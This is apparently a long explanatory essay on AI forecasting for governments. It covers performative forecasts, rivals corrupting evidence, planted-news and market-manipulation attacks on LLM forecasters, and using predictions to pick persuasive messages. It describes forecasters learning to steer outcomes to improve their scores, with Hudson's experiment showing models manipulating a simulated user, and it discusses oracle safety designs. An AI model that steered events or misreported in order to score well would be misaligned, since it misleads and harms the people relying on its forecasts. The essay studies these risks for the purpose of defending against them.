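FutureSearch charged $8 for one forecast. At that price, a government could get new forecasts on 500 questions every day for about $4,000. It could ask about the border disputes, shaky coalitions and arms shipments that its analysts have no time to study.

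In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want leaders to have AI forecasts in crises. They suggest asking whether China will invade Taiwan this decade, or whether a given strategy would make a third world war more likely. They also hope people will trust the forecasts more if AI systems from different organisations reach similar ones. In Fearon's terms, similar forecasts might give rivals the shared estimate they need for a deal.

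Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that AI was already about as accurate as the best humans at some kinds of forecasting, including geopolitics. This claim was premature in early 2025, when Metaculus' Pros were still well ahead of the bots, but the 2026 results support it for short-range questions. The questions Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for leaders are mostly long-range or causal, and there is much less evidence that AI can forecast those well.

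A forecaster could also help a government judge a rival's resolve. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering" and ignored the warning. They had reason to, because Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. A forecaster would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as troop movements, spending and how the same leaders behaved in earlier crises. An AI system can review far more of this evidence in an hour than a team of analysts can.

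Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might work out secrets without any spying. In an extreme case, it could roughly reconstruct a cabinet's private discussions from public information about its members. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies could exploit patterns in how the United States runs its operations. The paper leaves open how far AI can infer secrets in this way.

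Speed is another advantage in a crisis, but a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human approval of military decisions could become a reflexive click of "accept". A fast forecast that is slightly wrong can also be worse than no forecast. Suppose peace is worth 52 to a state, attacking first 50 and being attacked first 40. The state should wait unless its chance of being attacked is above about 17%. Models overestimated the chance of rare events in the Freeciv tests, and a similar error in a crisis could lead a government to attack a rival that was not planning to attack it.

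### How a rival can respond

A state can defend against a rival's forecasts by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south and the defender can guard only one. If the defender guards the north 70% of the time, an attacker that knows this will go south and find it undefended 70% of the time. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will find its target undefended only half the time, however well it understands the defender.

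Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. A superhuman planner might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but it could still have failed. The argument applies even more strongly to today's forecasting models, which are far less capable than the machines Weisiger discusses.

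Governments can't decide everything at random, because an army needs roads, fuel and weeks of preparation, and leaders have voters and allies to satisfy. A good forecaster can exploit these constraints even when the final decision is random.

The rival can also corrupt the evidence. Suppose an attack is coming in 20% of the weeks in which tensions are high. Fuel trucks move to the border before 90% of attacks and in only 10% of quiet weeks. If an analyst sees the trucks, the chance of an attack rises to:

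(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

Suppose the rival learns that someone is watching and starts sending trucks to the border in half of all quiet weeks. Seeing trucks there now means only a 31% chance of an attack. If the rival also hides the trucks before half of its attacks, that chance drops to 18%, and a sighting gives the analyst almost no information. A forecaster trained on the old pattern would still estimate 69%. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that AI systems can fail in this way when conditions differ from those in their training data.

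AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions. War on the Rocks warns that US military systems fed on data from the open internet could base recommendations on fabricated events. Brenner argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that limits on data and the nature of AI reasoning will keep AI from ending intelligence surprises.

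However, deception also burdens the state that attempts it. Moving fuel trucks for show uses fuel and wears out the trucks, and hiding real movements slows an attack. A better forecaster can therefore help its owner even when the rival sometimes fools it. Nobody can estimate the size of this benefit from the live tests, because the bots in them forecast events whose participants mostly had no reason to deceive them.

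### Forecasts don't choose aims

A government that has a forecast must still decide how much the predicted outcome matters. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. By judgment they mean deciding what matters and how much.

In the earlier example, B has a 60% chance of being reluctant. If a war costs A 10, taking 85 is worth 69 on average, so A should take the risk. If A's leaders think the lives lost in a war should count as a cost of 30, taking 85 is worth only 61, so A should take 65 instead. The forecast is the same in both cases, and making it more accurate would not help the leaders decide which cost to use.

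In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgments are:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgments | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

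A clever enemy will probably respond to AI by changing the problem, for example by attacking an alliance's unity instead of its tanks. It will probably also use disinformation and moral controversy to target the judgment of the people in charge.

"Prediction and Judgment: Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War" argues that people must still supply judgment when machines make predictions. That argument still holds, but the paper's view of prediction is out of date. It was written before language models could forecast well, and it treats sparse data as a serious weakness of machines. Language models now match top human forecasters on many one-off political events, for which there is little directly comparable data. People may therefore keep the final say over strategy mainly because they must choose its aims, even if machines become better at predicting its results.

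### Leaders who don't listen, and leads that don't last

Good forecasts have not changed governments much so far. IARPA's tournaments showed more than a decade ago that crowds of amateurs could forecast geopolitical events well. Yet Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that US intelligence agencies were still giving policymakers the same sort of analysis they had given them for decades. Earlier attempts to make crowd forecasting a permanent part of the agencies' work had failed for bureaucratic reasons. Britain did better with its forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, so such failure is avoidable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later recommended that the US director of national intelligence take up crowd forecasting again.

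AI forecasts could meet the same resistance. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) likewise predicts that an advantage will come less from faster computation than from systems that show their uncertainty and adapt better than the enemy's. A state whose leaders use its forecasts might well do better than a rival that has a slightly better forecaster but ignores it.

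A lead in the forecasting model itself may also last only months. Only a few countries produce the most advanced AI models, but Pruet and colleagues write that many groups are "not far behind", though they give no figure for the delay. Forecasting skill seems to spread especially fast. Hobbyists have built many of the best bots, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters.

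A forecasting lead of even a few months could be long enough to matter in a crisis, since the one that led to the First World War lasted less than six weeks. Access to secret information might preserve a lead for longer. Two states running identical models could get different forecasts if only one of them has intercepted the other's messages.

If rivals end up with similar forecasters, they should disagree less about who would win a war when the important facts are public, though both may still be very unsure. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that nobody can confidently predict a war in which both sides use AI that adapts, and that this uncertainty should push rivals toward cooperation. Fearon's model partly supports this. Two states that both put their chances of winning at 50% have plenty of possible deals, because shared uncertainty doesn't prevent agreement the way it can be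 prevented when both are confident of winning. But in the same model, war remains a danger when one state expects to become much weaker, even if the rivals share the same forecast or are equally unsure.

### What is known about government use

Little public information exists about how governments use AI forecasters. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that intelligence agencies' use of AI is almost entirely secret but appears to serve many purposes, probably including predicting people's movements and identifying targets. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an essay on US intelligence failures, describes REASON, an IARPA tool for analysts. The essay argues that earlier stages of intelligence work, such as collecting public information, have become more efficient, while improvements in forecasting itself remain "largely unrealized".

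These accounts describe the tools' purpose, but outsiders can't tell from them whether agencies' AI forecasts are accurate or whether a leader has ever changed a decision because of one. The best public measurements of AI forecasting accuracy still come from civilian tests such as ForecastBench and Metaculus' tournaments.

A government could learn much more from a fairly simple trial in which it randomly assigns questions to analysts with or without an AI forecaster, scores their answers as the questions resolve, and records which decisions changed. IARPA published the results of its human tournaments, so at least some of this work need not be secret.

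### Forecasting as part of strategy

Strategy depends on what other people will do, so any AI agent that outperformed the best human teams at strategy would probably rely in part on accurate forecasts of rivals and allies. One open question that Pruet and colleagues list is what would let AI surpass people at strategy and negotiation.

A small lead in forecasting accuracy could make a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan works only if the planner correctly predicts five of the opponent's responses in a row. If each prediction has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the plan works 33% of the time. At 90% it works 59% of the time, and at 95% it works 77% of the time. Real plans have fallbacks, so the difference would usually be smaller.

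Forecasting skill alone would not be enough for good strategy. A strategist has to think of the options and work out which questions matter, whereas forecasters in a tournament are given the questions. A strategist also needs causal forecasts of how a rival would react to each option, and models have done less well on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

The agent must also look far enough ahead. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, which are moves that look attractive but prove harmful several steps later. A planner who looks four moves ahead will walk into a trap that closes on the fifth, while one who looks five moves ahead will avoid it and can set such traps for others. A small improvement in planning could therefore produce a sudden advantage.

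A state also has to be able to carry out its plan. Weisiger points out that drones and other equipment don't survive long in a war between advanced armies, so the rate at which factories can replace them limits what even a brilliant planner can achieve. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power.

It may be hard to train an agent for war and negotiation. Pruet and colleagues conclude from recent history that AI can learn any task on which success is measurable, given enough computing power and data. But real wars and negotiations are few and slow, and their success is hard to measure. Simulations run quickly and take few resources, but an agent trained on them would learn to beat simulated opponents, which may not behave like real governments.

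Wargames against teams of experienced human planners would be a better test, especially if the humans could study the AI's habits between games and try to deceive it. Some teams could also receive the AI's forecasts. If those teams played as well as the AI, forecasting would account for most of its advantage. If they still lost, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as finding better options or planning further ahead.

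## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

A forecast that a bank is about to fail can cause the bank to fail if enough depositors read it and withdraw their money. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event. A forecast of whether a swimmer will keep her world record is not performative, because it has no effect on the record. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event, so a performative forecaster may be able to improve its score by using its forecasts to influence events.

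### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling. If people expect high inflation, they may buy goods before their savings lose value, which pushes prices up. Others are self-defeating. When an app predicts light traffic on a road, the prediction attracts more drivers to that road.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how three economists answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, while Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices. They showed that a public forecast can come true as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

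Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of some event, and publication can change that probability. A forecast of 0% can only be too low or exactly right, and a forecast of 100% can only be too high or exactly right. If the true chance changes without jumps as the published forecast changes, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% inclusive must be exactly right after publication. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

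There can be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast p of a bank run. Readers' reactions then make the chance of a run:

chance = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Published forecast | Chance of a bank run afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
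| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

A forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run on the bank would be correct once published. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the new chance, it ends up near 10% if it starts at 50%, and near 90% if it starts at 70%. Its forecasts would be well calibrated in either case, so readers could not tell from its good record that the newspaper had helped cause the bank runs it predicted.

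Sometimes there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or lower is wrong because the outbreak is then certain.

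The 1954 result doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps at a forecast of 50%. If the chance of an outbreak instead fell steadily, from 90% after a forecast of 0% to 10% after a forecast of 100%, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always be right on average, even when outcomes jump in response to forecasts, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. In the Covid example, it could toss a coin each time and publish either 49% or 51%. An outbreak would follow half the time, which matches the average forecast. But every outbreak would follow the lower forecast, so anyone who relied on these numbers would be misled. More generally, Perdomo points out that forecasts can be right on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

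### How accuracy can reward manipulation

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and publishing a forecast moves that chance halfway toward the forecast. If the forecaster reports r, the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5r, and the expected Brier score (lower is better) is:

(0.3 + 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.7 − 0.5r)r² = 0.30 − 0.10r

An honest report of 60% scores 0.24. A report of 100% raises the event's chance to 80% and scores better, at 0.20. The report is still 20 percentage points too high, which adds 0.04 to the score, but an event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance, which subtracts 0.08. If the original chance were 40%, the best report would be 0%, which would lower the chance to 20%.

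A forecaster can predict well by finding out what will happen or by making the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. A Brier score alone does not show which one a forecaster used.

The incentive to misreport is smaller when the forecaster has less influence. If publication moves the chance only a tenth of the way toward the forecast, the best-scoring report is about 61%. If it moves the chance four tenths of the way, the best-scoring report is 80%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive. With this kind of influence, the honest report scores best only if the event's chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

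Self-defeating forecasts create the opposite incentive, which is to understate confidence. In another of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes an election closer because the favorite's supporters don't bother to vote. Suppose the favorite would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody were confident. A published forecast of 73% would be correct, because it would lower the favorite's chance to 73%. But the forecaster gets its best expected score by saying 68%, which leaves the favorite with a 76% chance.

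In the bank example, the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting a 100% chance of a run. That forecast makes the actual chance about 95% and has an expected Brier score of 0.054, while the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimize its Brier score would therefore cause a run at a bank that would probably have survived.

### When a model would act on this

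Even when manipulation would improve a model's score, whether the model manipulates depends on how developers train and choose it. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions that had already resolved, so it could not improve its score by changing the outcomes.

Developers may also retrain a model on events that its earlier forecasts influenced. If each round of training treats those outcomes as given, it still doesn't reward the model for steering them. Suppose the model wrongly forecasts 80% in the example above. The chance becomes 70%, so the next version learns to forecast 70%. That makes the chance 65%, and later versions approach the fixed point of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods lead to fixed points in this way. When there are several fixed points, as with the bank, the starting forecast determines which one the model reaches.

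The danger is greater if the model earns rewards for forecasts that people read before the event. When the model tried different reports, 100% would score better than 60%, and reinforcement learning would make it more likely to give extreme reports, even if it did not understand why they score better.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways in which a model could come to manipulate outcomes:

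- It might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, including the effect of publication.
- Developers or markets might select the models with the best live records.
- A model trained only on history might learn the general aim of scoring well, and then apply it in a setting where it knows it can influence events.
- Developers might build powerful models with methods other than today's gradual adjustment of a network's weights.

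Selecting among models can also favor manipulation, which is easy to overlook because each model's own training could be harmless. Suppose a company tests many models, each with its own readers, and keeps the ones with the best scores. On questions like the 60% example, a model that always said 100% would average 0.20, while an honest model would average 0.24 (lower is better). After about 400 independent questions, this lead would typically reach two standard errors. The company might then keep the manipulative model, believing it was the better forecaster.

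Hudson showed in a small artificial world that models learn to manipulate when training rewards it. The models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose an action based on their predictions. Hudson deliberately let the training reward reflect how the predictions affected the user's choice. The models became more accurate about the chosen action by steering the user toward predictable ones. Their predictions about the other actions got worse, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

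### Changing the scoring rule

One remedy is to audit the forecaster and penalize it for misreporting. In the 60% example, if the expected penalty equals the squared gap between the report and 60%, the forecaster's best report falls from 100% to 65%. With a penalty ten times as large, it falls to 60.5%. Chan shows that no penalty of this kind makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit would work, but the auditor would need a good estimate of the true chance. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

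For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to the event's real chance after publication. In the 60% example, one such rule lowers the best report to 62%, and the event's chance becomes 61%. But this rule penalizes a small error about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%, so a model trained with it might learn very little about events near 50%. They also prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy penalizes errors much more at some probabilities than at others.

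Such a rule also doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. In the bank example, the rule just described would give the highest score at around 90%, so an almost perfectly honest forecaster would still get its best score by causing a run. Reversing the rule would favor 10% instead, but the designer would have to know beforehand which outcome was bad.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small, and that error grows with the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The best-scoring report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. This is large enough to matter in many decisions, though real forecasts may have less influence than those in the simulation.

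A prediction market reduces the problem in a different way. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, none can gain much by steering the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's forecast is then close to a fixed point.

### A forecast for each possible action

Boeken and colleagues propose asking for conditional forecasts. In the Covid example, the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions instead of guessing which level governments will choose.

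This method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. A forecast that they won't enjoy a particular restaurant may lead them to order a cheap dish there, which makes the forecast come true. Listing every dish as a separate action would help. The method also relies on conditional forecasting, which models are still weak at.

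Conditional forecasts also let a forecaster lie about actions nobody takes. Suppose a company can choose project A, with a 50% chance of success, or project B, with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company chooses A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says A has only a 20% chance, the company chooses B, and the forecaster's honest 25% for B earns a better expected score of 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, and the company has halved its chance of success.

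Hudson's solution is to score two forecasters relative to each other. For each project, the company uses the more favorable forecast. If one forecaster says 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, the company still chooses A, and the liar's Brier score is worse by 0.09 on average. If both say 20%, the company chooses B and they tie, but either could win by telling the truth about A. A forecaster also gains nothing by steering the company toward a predictable project, because its rival's score improves by the same amount.

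Hudson proves that among scoring systems that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee that the user chooses the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. In the artificial world with eight actions, the competition stopped models from learning to manipulate and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real models have different information, or may share a mistake that neither would correct. Forecasts for the actions not chosen can also be wrong, though not by enough to change the choice.

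Boeken and colleagues describe two other solutions. In one, the user pays the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This aligns their interests, but the user has to put a value on every outcome and know roughly how much better the best action is than the next best.

The other solution is to score only the forecaster's own error and ignore how unpredictable the event was. In the 60% example, an honest report would then score 0 and a report of 100% would score 0.04, so the forecaster would do better by being honest. To estimate this error, the user must see several outcomes produced under the same forecast and the same action. That is easy in a game like Freeciv but not for a central bank, which makes each decision only once.

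### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest rewarding a forecaster only when its forecast stays secret. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Each time it answers, there is a small chance that an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the forecast. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward whatever happens.

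The oracle can't influence an event through a forecast that nobody reads, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the 60% example, its forecast would be 60%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same idea in a diagram of causes and effects. The real world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

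The drawback is that people read a forecast of what would have happened if they had not read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company made its normal profit if the forecast stayed secret, but 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast if investors and customers saw it. The network learned to predict normal profits almost perfectly. But when investors and customers saw a correct forecast that a company's normal profit would be 6, the company made 7.8.

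To come true after publication, the forecast would have had to be 10.5, well above the profit the company would have made without it. Investors might not prefer that number. For warnings, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is often more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because people act on them. One example is a forecast of how an epidemic would unfold if nobody responded.

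The design has practical drawbacks. If 1% of forecasts stay secret, the developers need about 10,000 questions to get 100 they can score, and they must do without the 100 forecasts they hide. When one oracle's answer is hidden, they also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. As AI forecasts become common, it will be harder to create cases in which nobody has seen a similar forecast.

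The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give up some reward now to make later questions easier. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this property myopia and treats it as separate from the choice between predicting the real world and predicting one in which the forecast has no influence.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to train a predictor that never learns to prefer one outcome over another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and that the results of its published forecasts never affect that round of training. Developers also may not choose between versions by comparing how well each did after release. Later events can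 enter the data for a future round, but only as ordinary observations.

The data distinguish facts from claims. If a newspaper writes that a bank is insolvent, the data record that the newspaper said so, and the predictor has to estimate whether the bank is in fact insolvent. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people write, along with their goals and deceptions.

A disinterested predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. In the bank example, separate software would query it for the chance of a run if the newspaper published 10%, 20% and so on. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate if published. The software would then select one using written rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to prefer the safest forecast. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the software could select the one that came closest.

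People would then have to decide openly which self-fulfilling forecast to publish. This is easy in the bank example, but a forecast could also determine which of two companies investors support. Whoever wrote the rules for choosing would have some power over the result, even if the predictor was honest.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that:

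chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ initial share × enrichment

If predictors are grouped by training score before training begins, the initial share is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. Enrichment is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If one in a million were dangerous and training could multiply this by 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The initial share should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise at random. Enrichment should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

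The proposal is a list of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet produced a complete algorithm for sorting facts from claims. Their guarantee also does not cover people misusing an honest predictor or several predictors interacting. Competition could weaken it further, because if customers abandon predictors with poor live records, the market will favor predictors that influence the outcomes they forecast, even if no developer selects for this.

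### Planted news

People outside the company can also corrupt a forecast. Once investors or voters act on a forecast, anyone who would benefit from a different number has a reason to tamper with the evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such tampering, because they assume that nobody has manipulated the training data and leave hostile inputs to later work.

A single fabricated article can reverse a language model's forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested an attacker who knows only the forecasting question and has no access to the model or its searches. They used questions about stocks and questions from real prediction markets. On every leading model they tested, one fabricated article that reached the model reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. The models followed the article even though they could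 not verify it.

The thorough searching that helps AI match top human forecasters also makes it more vulnerable to fabricated articles. Systems built like two leading commercial forecasters looked for every related article and found the fabricated one in about 90% of runs. If both results held together, one article would reverse roughly 70% of opposing forecasts.

Stricter filtering doesn't necessarily protect a forecaster from planted news. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested planted news on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, with an archive of 17.4 million articles. A better-calibrated forecaster that filtered its articles more strictly was more vulnerable, because planted articles made up a larger share of those that remained. For example, if a search returns 20 real articles and two fake ones written to look highly relevant, a strict filter might keep five real ones and both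 fakes, which raises the fakes' share from 9% to 29%.

Defenses exist, but they are easy to get around or disrupt the system's normal operation. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested three: accepting only approved publishers, forecasting from each article separately before combining the forecasts, and screening out unnatural text. Each was easy to bypass. Zhang and Stadie found that a combination of defenses withstood four fabricated articles but not sixteen. It also changed 29% of the system's decisions when there was no attack, and discarded 39% of the genuine news.

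Both experiments planted the articles in a controlled setting. On the real internet, an attacker would have to get a fake article into search results, and a journalist or the subject of the story might expose it. The experiments therefore show how easily false evidence misleads the models once they find it, but not how often a real attack would succeed.

### Manipulated prices

Many AI forecasters read prediction markets, so someone can influence their forecasts by trading in those markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that randomly shifted the prices in 817 markets and recorded the prices hourly. The effects partly faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading volume or an outside source of probability estimates.

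Consistent with this, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* cites reports that attempts to manipulate Polymarket's odds in a US presidential election, a much larger market, failed. But many Polymarket questions attract far less trading, and an AI system may read those prices too. A model that copies market prices, as GPT-4.5 did, would repeat a false price almost unchanged in its forecasts. Manipulated prices could also affect later models if developers use them as training data.

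AI forecasts could make markets harder to manipulate by giving traders an outside estimate, but only if the forecasts don't depend on the market price. If the AI copies a manipulated price and traders treat its forecast as independent confirmation, that price could last longer than it would have without the AI.

Attacks on performative forecasts are especially hard to detect because they can improve the forecaster's score. In the 60% example, suppose a fake article persuades the forecaster to publish 90%, and people acting on that forecast raise the event's chance to 75%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.21, better than the 0.24 it would have earned by honestly reporting 60%.

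## Predicting people in order to influence them

Someone can use a forecast to influence people without publishing it. Suppose a campaign wants voters to support a new tax. It writes many messages, predicts how voters would respond to each, sends the one it expects to win the most support, and uses the responses to improve its next predictions. A shop could do the same with discounts, or a negotiator with offers. The gain depends on how much the messages differ in their effects and how well the campaign can predict which ones work best.

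### What prediction adds

Assume that the true effects of the messages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the campaign's predictions are normally distributed too. Picking a message at random gives the average effect. Picking the message with the best prediction gains, on average:

gain = correlation × standard deviation × m

The correlation is between the predicted and true effects. The number m is how many standard deviations the highest of several random draws typically lies above the average. It is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

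| Candidate messages | Gain at correlation 0.5 | Gain at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 5.8 points |

If a campaign has 100 messages and the correlation between their predicted and actual effects is 0.5, better predictions could help more than writing ten times as many messages. But choosing between messages helps little if they all work about equally well. If their effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, even perfect predictions would make the chosen message only 1.3 points better than the average of the 100.

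The campaign could also test its 100 messages on real people. Suppose answers on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation of 25 points across people. The campaign would need about 5,200 people to rank the messages as accurately as predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with the messages' true effects, and about 67,000 to match predictions with a correlation of 0.9.

Prediction and testing work better together. If the campaign can recruit 6,000 people, it gains about 2.6 points by testing all 100 messages equally, and about 4.1 by first using the weaker predictions to pick ten messages and testing only those.

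### Predicting average responses

Language models can predict the results of many social-science experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, it was 0.90.

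A campaign shouldn't put 0.85 into the formula above, though. Those experiments covered many topics, and a model can score well across them by recognizing that some treatments are much stronger than others. A campaign has to choose among messages with the same aim, so megastudies are a closer test, because each tries many treatments on the same outcome. In a later version of the research, the team found lower correlations across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

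GPT-4 also exaggerated the size of the effects. This does little harm if the campaign only needs to pick the best message, but it could lead the campaign to pay for one that isn't worth its cost. Newer models seem to exaggerate less, at least in economics. In Vivalt's test, the measured effect was about 0.086 standard deviations larger for every extra 0.10 that GPT-6 Astra forecast. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, so describing the audience and the message in detail may improve a campaign's forecasts.

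Politics may be harder to predict than most subjects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a system that correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The system was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which political campaigns often involve too.

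People also make many important decisions in groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, reran three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved, and another whether they trust a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. GPT-4o played each participant based on a real respondent's survey answers. Some participants decided alone, some discussed the question as equals, and some advised a leader who made the decision.

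The simulations matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals. For groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. That is weak evidence, since guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least as well 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have seen the human results in training, because they came out in 2022. More usefully for a campaign, adding the simulated answers to an unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate of the effect.

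Training on past experiments can improve these predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on data from 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36% better than before the training. A company that runs thousands of its own experiments could train a model the same way, using data its rivals would not have.

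### Predicting one person

A forecaster can predict how a crowd will respond while knowing very little about anyone in it. If a message persuades 60% of people, a forecaster who knows only that figure can predict the share persuaded in a random crowd of 10,000 to within about one percentage point, but will mispredict 40% of the individuals.

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict individual choices. Its developers fine-tuned an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices, such as picking between gambles, that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Given what a person has seen and chosen so far in an experiment, Centaur predicts their next choice.

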